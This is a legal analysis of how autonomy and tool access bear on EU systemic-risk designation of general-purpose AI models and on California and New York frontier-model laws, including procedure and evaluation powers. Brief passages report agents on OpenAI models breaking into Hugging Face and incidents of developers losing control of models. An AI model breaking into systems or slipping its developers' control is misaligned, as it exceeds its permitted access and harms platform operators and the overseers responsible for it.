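# Autonomy criteria in EU systemic-risk designation and US state frontier AI laws

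## Where autonomy appears in these laws

The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) all place duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. The AI Act covers nearly every kind of AI, from CV-sorting software to chatbots, and has a separate chapter on large models. The two state laws apply only to developers of the largest models and mainly require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. All three laws refer to autonomy, roughly how far an AI model or system can act without a person directing or checking each step.

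The EU, California and New York all include autonomy in their definitions of AI. The EU also uses it to help decide which models face extra rules. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. California and New York include autonomous conduct in their definitions of "catastrophic risk", which cover large-scale harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

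### Models, agents and training compute

The AI Act regulates both AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained core of a product. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, it becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Large language models are the usual example.

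California and New York use the term "foundation model" for nearly the same thing: a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The legal analysis *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the two categories as largely synonymous. Both are broader than "frontier models", the small group with the most advanced capabilities.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, for example by calling software tools. Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it through many steps. When a user asks for help arranging a trip, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent built on the same model might search for flights, fill in the booking form and pay. The autonomy of the finished product therefore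 depends partly on the model and partly on the harness and the permissions that come with it, which is awkward for laws that attach their most important duties to the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough proxy for capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the EU threshold at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Such a model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (a systemic-risk model), and its provider has extra duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most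 advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The threshold in the state laws is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and counting rule.

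The EU and state thresholds differ in legal effect as well as size. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not a frontier model in California or New York. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below both thresholds, but the Commission could still designate it, and its autonomy could be one of the grounds. The state laws would not cover it, however long it can run unattended, because they have no way to designate a model below their threshold.

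The Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and send recommendations to the Legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does fairly well on these criteria, though outside verification is probably its weakest point. A test based on autonomy would do worse, since no one can observe how autonomously a model behaves before it exists.

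### Autonomy in the definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and it may adapt after deployment. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Autonomy is required, so a system with none is outside the definition, but "varying levels" sets no minimum above zero.

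*Recital 12* in the Act's preamble explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary condition, but one that excludes only systems designed to operate solely with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets the condition, provided that it produces the output by itself and no one has specified that output exactly. By the same reasoning, an old-fashioned expert system that recommends a diagnosis from a doctor's entries would also meet the condition.

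At one point the guidelines refer to "some reasonable degree" of independence, which sounds like a slightly higher bar than the recital's. They don't explain what "reasonable" changes, and their examples suggest it changes very little.

Whether software counts as AI under the Act depends mostly on whether it infers, and has little to do with how independently it acts. The guidelines exclude spreadsheets, database queries, and programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, because they do not infer in the relevant sense or do so only in a narrow way. The guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, because its method is a classical heuristic. Once a game begins, such a program can choose every move with no human help, which is a good deal of autonomy in the ordinary sense. A spam filter trained on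 labelled emails falls within the definition, even though it only sorts messages into two groups.

The guidelines do not fully separate autonomy from inference. They describe inference as the key to a system's autonomy, and they explain some of the exclusions by the systems' limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously" their output. Autonomy in that passage is closer to flexibility in how a system arrives at its answer than to freedom from supervision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

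A low bar has limited effect because the Act's rules apply to an AI system only if it falls into a further category, such as a prohibited practice or a high-risk use, and most systems do not. An estimate made when the Commission was preparing its proposal for the Act was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The state definitions closely resemble the European one. California and New York both define an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. All three definitions draw on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also refers to AI systems that vary in their levels of autonomy. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations.

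The American phrase is most sensibly read as saying that AI models as a class differ in how autonomous they are, and that the law covers them wherever they fall in that range. Read literally, it could instead require a single model to be more autonomous at some times than at others, which would be a strange test for a law about catastrophic risk. Neither state's definitions explain the phrase, but this hardly affects the scope of the laws. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model if it meets the test for a foundation model, whether it books flights on its own or only answers questions in a chat window.

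The EU puts the phrase in its definition of an AI *system*, while the states put it in their definitions of a *model*. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), does not mention autonomy, so in the EU a model's own autonomy first becomes relevant when the Commission considers whether to designate it.

A more recent EU proposal contains a definition that depends on what software can do unaided. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, describes a consumer-protection bill that the Commission presented on 11 November 2026. The bill defines an "automated system" as software that can, without the need for human intervention, carry out actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. A chatbot that only recommends a product would presumably not qualify, although it is an AI system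 under the AI Act's definition.

### Are agents covered?

Because the definition requires so little autonomy, it can also cover highly autonomous systems. This is the Commission's main reason for thinking that the AI Act needs no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its public help desk for the Act, describes an agent as receiving input from its environment and executing actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls (structured requests to other software). An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model, and it will usually also have some form of interface, which makes the whole thing an AI system. The entry concludes that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for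 both apply.

An agent can come under two sets of rules at once. As a system, it is subject to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, to transparency rules if it interacts with people or generates content, and eventually to the high-risk requirements if its use falls into that class. The model inside it, which a different company may provide, is subject to the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it as a systemic-risk model.

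The Commission hedges this position more than its conclusion suggests. It writes "typically" and "usually" because the law does not define "agent" and people use the word for different kinds of artefacts. In the summer of 2026, the Commission still called its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its view and warned that the current definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. This concern has some basis in the text, since Article 3(1) mentions "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs but does not mention actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

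Still, the objection seems weak if it is about coverage. The list follows the words "such as", so it is open-ended. The Commission's guidelines also describe a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention, which fairly describes an agent sending a payment. Lagodinsky's concern is stronger if it is about whether rules written for systems with a stated purpose suit software that chooses its own steps, because a broad definition cannot settle that question.

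The California and New York laws impose duties on the developer of a frontier model, and those duties apply whether or not the model runs inside an agent.

### When the laws apply

| Law | Adopted | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 (definitions); 2 August 2025 (duties of general-purpose model providers); 2 August 2026 (Commission's enforcement powers over those providers) | European Commission, through its AI Office, for model providers; mostly national authorities for AI systems |
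| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended text in 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services implements the law |

The AI Act applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The next day, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement had started and mentioned AI agents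 among the products that general-purpose models support. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of this timetable just before enforcement began. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the definition of an AI system or delay the Commission's powers over model providers.

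New York enacted a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed it and replaced it with one whose main definitions match California's almost word for word. The replacement will apply in January 2027.

When agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws that an authority could already enforce against a model developer. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and the RAISE Act would start to apply more than five months later.

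## What the EU criterion on autonomy and tool access says

The EU's criterion on autonomy, in point (e) of Annex XIII, mentions only a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". It applies to only one of the two routes by which a model can become a systemic-risk model.

### The two routes in Article 51

Article 51(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as a systemic-risk model. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and methods, including benchmarks. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to the standard in point (a). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning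 from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet point (a), so nobody has to prove what it can do. A model trained with fewer operations can still meet point (a) if it matches the most advanced models on suitable tests. Those tests could include long tasks that a model has to complete alone, so autonomy might matter here too, although Article 51 does not mention it. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which adjust the details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure.

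Annex XIII applies to point (b). According to the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, part of a law firm's online guide to the Act, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria:

- (a) the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) training compute, or substitutes for it such as estimated cost, time or energy;
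- (d) the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy and tools;
- (f) impact on the EU's internal market through reach, which the law presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The word "shall" means the Commission must consider all seven criteria. The annex does not weight them or specify how many must support designation. Only point (f) contains a numerical threshold.

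### Reading point (e)

Point (e) is mainly about "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". It then lists four factors after the words "including considering": the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new ones, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

On a strict reading, the Commission considers autonomy only as far as tests show it, so a provider's claim that its model is "fully autonomous" would count for little. This reading suits autonomy reasonably well, but not tools. Whether a model has access to a web browser depends on how someone has set it up, which an official could learn from the product documentation without running a benchmark.

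The preamble supports a looser reading. *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and its examples include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, "or the tools it has access to". Benchmarks are missing from the list, so autonomy and tools appear as considerations in their own right. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, also lists scalability and access to tools alongside capability evaluations. A recital cannot override the annex, but it can help interpret it, and "including considering" is vague enough to allow the looser reading.

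The Act does not define autonomy, scalability or tools for this purpose. The annex uses the word "level" but gives no scale or minimum. "Scalability" could mean that a model improves when its developer uses more compute, or that a user can run many copies at once. The second meaning makes more sense next to autonomy, because a person can run a thousand copies only if most of them need no attention. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act, so it could add a definition or a minimum level without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

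### Where the wording came from

The wording dates from the last weeks of the negotiations in 2023. Parliament had wanted duties for all foundation models, while the Council, which represents the member states, had focused on general-purpose AI systems. On 5 November, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, presented a draft with stricter duties for the most powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), this led to a dispute over how to identify those models. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that members of Parliament then suggested criteria that could change with the technology.

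The first draft of the annex did not mention autonomy. It appeared in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 28 November to the member states' ambassadors, and had three criteria: the size of the model or its data, the cost of training, and "performance benchmarks". The compute threshold was then 10^26 operations. A model could also be classified separately on the basis of its reach, with its own presumption at 10,000 business users.

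About a week later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) came close to the final annex. Its file name dates it to 6 December and labels it the fourth version. It expanded point (e), which had referred only to benchmarks, to include the model's "degree of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The proposal also lowered the threshold to 10^25 and moved reach from the article to the annex. It marks changes against version 2, so the words on autonomy may have first appeared in an intermediate draft.

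An editing slip in this draft seems to have removed a noun before the bracket in "including considering the (i.e. number of tasks". The missing word may have been "generality", since the bracket contains two ordinary signs of it, the number of tasks a model can do without further training and its ability to learn new ones. Autonomy and tools come after the closing bracket. If so, the drafters saw autonomy and tools as separate from generality, and the final text blurred the distinction by removing the bracket.

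Neither the Council's note nor the Commission's proposal explains why autonomy and tools went into the annex. The closest they come is a draft recital in the Commission's proposal, most of which is now recital 110. According to that recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and are influenced by several other factors, including "the degree of autonomy of the model" and its access to tools. It also mentions that models might control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure or copy themselves. This explains why the drafters associated autonomy with risk, but not why they made it a criterion for deciding whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

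The negotiators reached a provisional deal on foundation models during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the outcome as close to the Commission's proposal. The new criterion seems to have attracted little attention. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relaying a Euractiv report, gave business users and parameters as examples of the criteria. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the deal, discussed most of the annex but mentioned autonomy only as an influence on systemic risk.

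The text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 (preserved as *Annex IXc* on a website about the Act) still had "degree of autonomy". The final Act has "level", the word that Article 3(1) uses to define an AI system. This looks like a linguistic edit and probably changes nothing.

### How much autonomy can count for

In effect, the test in Article 51(1)(b) is whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, not whether it is autonomous or even dangerous. On the most natural reading, autonomy is therefore evidence of equivalence. A model that can complete a long and difficult software project without help can probably also plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, all of which the most advanced models do well. Autonomy on easy tasks is much weaker evidence. A model that can spend days copying figures from invoices into a database works quite independently,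 but it may be far less capable than the most advanced models.

On a stronger reading, high autonomy could justify designation even if the model's other capabilities were modest. The main support for this reading is the European Commission's statement, in its help-desk entry on agents, that factors like autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". "Decisive" would be a surprising word if autonomy were only one indicator among many.

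But the statement also fits the evidential reading, since any factor can be decisive when the others are evenly balanced, and the Commission wrote only that these factors "can be" decisive. The stronger reading also has to be reconciled with recital 111, which requires an overall assessment, and with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A designation that relied on autonomy alone would therefore be open to challenge.

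The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) support a better argument for giving autonomy more weight. A model less capable than the leading ones could perhaps have an equivalent impact because it acts on so many things without supervision. But point (a), which is supposed to set the standard of comparison, describes only capabilities, not impact.

The word "impact" is left over from earlier drafts. In the Council's November version, a model could qualify through its capabilities under point (a) or its reach under point (b), and the Commission could designate others with capabilities or impact equivalent to "those of points a) and b)". "Impact" therefore referred to reach. The Commission's proposal removed the separate route for reach but kept the reference to it, and the annex still had that reference in February 2024. The final text refers only to point (a), so "impact" no longer has anything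 to be equivalent to.

This history suggests that "impact" mainly means reach. The recital supports this reading, since it includes "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that a widely used model can pose systemic risks even if its capabilities are well behind the frontier. Their main example is bias. A slight political slant matters little in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of them.

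Someone could make the same argument about autonomy, but it would have less support in the text. The recital names reach as a ground in its own right and point (f) gives it a presumption, while autonomy has neither. However, the Commission seems to see impact as somewhat broader than reach. It says in its questions and answers that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding", and scaffolding is another word for a harness.

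Counting users alone can also understate a model's impact. Röttger and colleagues defined reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. If five banks use an agent to process payments for millions of customers, the counts under points (f) and (g) might include only five businesses and a few hundred employees. Only point (e) of the annex would clearly cover the agent's independent activity.

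### Whose tools count?

Designation applies to a model. The Commission states in its questions and answers that the rules for general-purpose models apply "to the model itself", whatever its eventual use. Tools, however, mostly come with the harness. When an agent searches the web, the model produces a structured request, the harness runs the search and passes the results back, and the model then generates the next step. Strictly speaking, the model only receives and produces data and has no access to any tools, so the phrase "the tools it has access to" needs some interpretation to mean anything.

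The phrase could refer to the tools that the provider supplies, such as a search function or a space for running code. This reading is close to the ordinary meaning of "has access to", is easy to check, and holds providers responsible only for their own choices. But the result would depend heavily on which tools the provider bundles with the model. A provider could publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) without tools, and another company could add a browser and a payment service the next day. The published model would score nothing for tools, even though it had the same abilities as a model sold with them.

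Another reading is to count the tools that the model has learned to use. Developers now commonly train models to write function calls and interpret the results, and the model keeps that ability when another company builds a product around it. The Commission's help-desk entry fits this reading because it refers to "tool use of the model" instead of access to tools. However, a model trained on function calls in general can often use an unfamiliar tool if given a short description of it, so there may be no definite set of tools to count.

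The broadest reading would include any tool that someone could give the model. This is closest to the actual risk, and according to recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once deployers are using it. But almost any recent language model could be given almost any software tool, so the criterion would hardly distinguish one model from another. The wording also counts against this reading. The annex on documentation for downstream companies covers how a model "interacts or can be used to interact" with outside hardware or software, so the drafters knew how to refer to potential uses, but they wrote "has" in point (e).

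The second reading seems to fit a law about models best, with the provider's own tools as further evidence. If the provider sells its model with a browser and a command line (a text interface for running programs), that shows what it expects the model to handle. Tools that a downstream company adds are more useful as a way to learn what the model can do than as a feature of the model.

The same problem affects autonomy. How long a model can work without help depends partly on whether the harness saves its notes, restarts it after errors and lets it act without asking for permission. A downstream company can therefore make an agent more autonomous without changing the model, and if the Commission designated that model as a result, the extra duties would fall on the model's provider. This may be tolerable for a provider that offers its model only through its own servers, since it can restrict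 what customers do. A provider that has published its model's weights has much less control. The Commission acknowledges the difficulty in general terms in its questions and answers, where it calls deciding which measures belong at the model level and which at the system level an important question.

### A small model with strong agentic performance

Point (e) matters mainly for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the presumption applies to independent agents and simple chatbots alike, and autonomy would affect the classification only if the provider tried to rebut the presumption.

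Models below the threshold can be quite capable. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis, noted that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, and predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time". Under Recital 111, compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, so a model that takes a lot of compute to train as an agent moves closer to 10^25. The compute that customers use to run the finished model does not count, so a small model can achieve more by working for longer, or in a better harness, without getting closer to the threshold.

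Suppose that a company trains a coding model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

Synthetic data and later training on software tasks add another 0.8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. The table applies the seven criteria to this hypothetical model.

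| Criterion | The hypothetical model | Does it support designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 30 billion | No |
| (b) Training data | 15 trillion tokens, carefully filtered | Slightly, because of its quality |
| (c) Training compute | 3.5 × 10^24 operations | No |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Neutral |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Equals the most advanced models at repairing large programs, working for hours without help; well behind them in science and mathematics; cheap to run in thousands of copies; comes with a browser and a command line | Yes for autonomy, scalability and tools; mixed for the range of tasks |
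| (f) Reach | 2,000 registered business users in the EU | No, the presumption does not apply |
| (g) End-users | 40,000 registered | No |

The criteria measure different kinds of things. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to a model that matter because they help to predict what it can do, while point (e) concerns what it can do directly. If the Commission simply counted criteria, it would ignore this difference and the model would escape designation. When good test results are available, a low parameter count should carry little weight against them.

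The Act does not say whether a model has to match the leaders in general or only in one important area. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a method that favours general strength. The method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one weighted score and compares it with a reference model's score. Four of the six suggested benchmarks consist of exam-style questions or short programming exercises. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, involve longer software and machine-learning tasks that suit agents.

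Hobbhahn and colleagues would save effort by ruling out models that perform poorly on individual benchmarks, so the hypothetical model's weak science results might exclude it before anyone tested its agentic skills. Their worked example covered more than 30 models and used only the four shorter benchmarks. They chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference only as an illustration. A reference chosen in 2026 would have to be far stronger, though they recommend updating the method every six months. The study concerns high-impact capabilities under point (a) and represents the views of its three authors, so the Commission could approach equivalence under point (b) differently.

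On these facts, designation looks possible but easy to contest. The company would argue that its model is specialised, and that the law compares it with models that are strong in almost everything. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII makes autonomy, scalability and tools relevant to designation, and that thousands of unattended copies of a model with frontier-level programming ability could have an impact out of proportion to the number of customers. Its case would be much stronger if the model could also plan laboratory work or break into computer networks without help, or if it had 15,000 registered business users in the EU, which would trigger the presumption in point (f). The Commission would have almost no grounds to designate a chatbot of the same size that had the same 2,000 business customers but could not work alone.

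## How the Commission designates a model and what evidence of autonomy it can use

The Commission must follow the procedure in Article 52 of the AI Act to designate a model such as the hypothetical coding model above. Article 52 sets time limits for providers but none for the Commission, and it does not specify what evidence of autonomy the Commission needs.

### The procedure and its deadlines

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
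|---|---|---|
| Start of a case, with or without a qualified alert | Commission or scientific panel | None |
| Request for information or for access to the model | Commission | The Commission sets a period in each request |
| Comments on a planned designation | Provider | None in Article 52, but probably at least 10 working days under other rules |
| Decision | Commission | None |
| Challenge in the EU's General Court | Provider | Two months after notice of the decision |
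| Publication on the list of systemic-risk models | Commission | None, but it must keep the list up to date |
| Request for reassessment | Provider | No earlier than six months after the decision |

The Commission usually learns about models with high-impact capabilities from their providers. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, links this early deadline to developers planning large training runs and reserving the compute well in advance. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

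A company does not have to tell the Commission about a model that would qualify only through the criteria in Annex XIII, such as a highly autonomous model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission or the scientific panel has to notice such a model on its own.

*Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so the panel can send an alert without running its own tests. The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider. The Commission does not have to act on the alert.

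The Commission would normally request information next. *Article 91* (also in the European Commission's edition) lets it demand the documentation that a provider already has to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this documentation covers size, training data and compute. Annex XI requires evaluation results only for systemic-risk models. The Commission could therefore use the documentation to assess points (a) to (d) of Annex XIII but still have very little evidence for point (e).

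The panel can help fill this gap by asking the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks, which include advising on how to classify models.

The text less clearly allows the Commission to test a model when deciding whether to designate it. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The evaluation must either check a provider's compliance when documents are not enough or investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model awaiting designation is not yet in that category, and its provider may be complying with every rule that applies to it.

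Article 90(2) offers a way around this problem. After a qualified alert, the Commission may use its supervisory powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter can be whether a model meets Article 51. On this reading, an alert gives the Commission both a reason to investigate and a legal basis for demanding access. Without an alert, the AI Office would probably have to rely on published results and what it could learn as an ordinary user of the model.

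If the Commission has grounds for an evaluation, it can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, mentions access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model).

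Some of these rules are especially useful for testing agents. Evaluators can ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model, and the provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, a usage limit that has no effect on a ten-minute chat could stop a two-day software task before it finishes. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which should make it harder for the provider to learn the tasks and train its next model on them.

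A provider of a model above the compute threshold can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Article 52 provides no equivalent opportunity when the Commission designates a model based on Annex XIII. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, so the Commission would have to let the provider comment before designating the model.

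Article 94 of the AI Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, which normally include at least 10 working days to respond to a planned measure. The article is in the chapter on supervision, so it is debatable whether it covers designations. The separate 21-day minimum in the July regulation applies to European Commission proceedings that may lead to a fine.

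A provider that fails to persuade the Commission can challenge the designation in court. EU judges usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but since *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, they have also checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. A designation that depended on one disputed benchmark might not meet that standard.

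After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Progress by other companies may be the easiest reason to find, because a designated model that stays the same will fall behind the most advanced ones. The Commission can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

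### The cross-reference to Article 90(1)(a)

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model following a qualified alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which covers models that pose a concrete risk. Point (b), which covers models that meet the conditions in Article 51, seems the more obvious provision to cite. Read literally, Article 52(4) would not allow a designation after a warning that a model is as capable as the most advanced models.

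This may well be a drafting mistake. Article 51(1)(b) mentions a qualified alert without limiting it to either ground. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models "that should possibly be classified" as systemic-risk models, and the European Commission's *Recital 163* gives both grounds as reasons for follow-up. Article 90 is loosely drafted elsewhere too. It requires every alert to include the contact point for the provider of the "model with systemic risk", even if the alert only suggests that the model should be classified as one.

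One possible explanation for the cross-reference is that it reserves alerts under point (a) for the discretionary cases. A model meets Article 51(1)(b) only once the Commission has decided that it does, so the panel cannot strictly suspect in advance that a model "meets" that condition. Alerts under point (b) would then concern models that already have high-impact capabilities but whose providers have not notified them, and Article 52(1) gives the Commission a separate power to designate those. However, this explanation fits poorly with Annex XIII, whose criteria concern capability and reach, not whether anyone has identified a concrete risk.

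The two readings differ little in practice, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. If the panel warned that a small model could complete week-long projects alone, the Commission could treat the warning as information and open its own case. The cross-reference would mainly matter to a provider seeking to challenge the decision on procedural grounds.

### Changing the criteria by delegated act

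A delegated act on Annex XIII could define autonomy, set a minimum level of it, name a test for point (e), or add a presumption like the one for business users. It is less clear whether the act could add a new criterion, since Article 52(4) only mentions "specifying and updating the criteria" already in the annex.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated the conditions for using this power. The Commission holds it for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

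The Commission does not seem to have used the power. Its page on Article 52, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, describes the power but does not mention any act adopted under it. The Omnibus did not change Annex XIII. It added an Annex XIV that mentions "Agentic AI", but only as an example in a list of codes for bodies seeking authorisation to assess high-risk systems.

A delegated act would be poorly suited to setting a specific test score. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating their benchmark method every six months, and the objection period alone could take that long. A definition of autonomy, or a rule about the conditions for testing it, would stay useful longer.

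### The scientific panel and the AI Office's evaluators

The Commission formed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 by appointing 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), most of them work in academia, and their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms.

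According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can have no more than three members from any one country, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association. The panel includes several current and former researchers from a University of Cambridge centre. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, was also the lead author of an earlier Commission study of general-purpose models under the Act.

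The panel was set up too late to do most of its first intended job. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's qualified alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. The panel did not exist for the first ten of those twelve months. The Brussels Times reported that it had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. In October, the Commission convened a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

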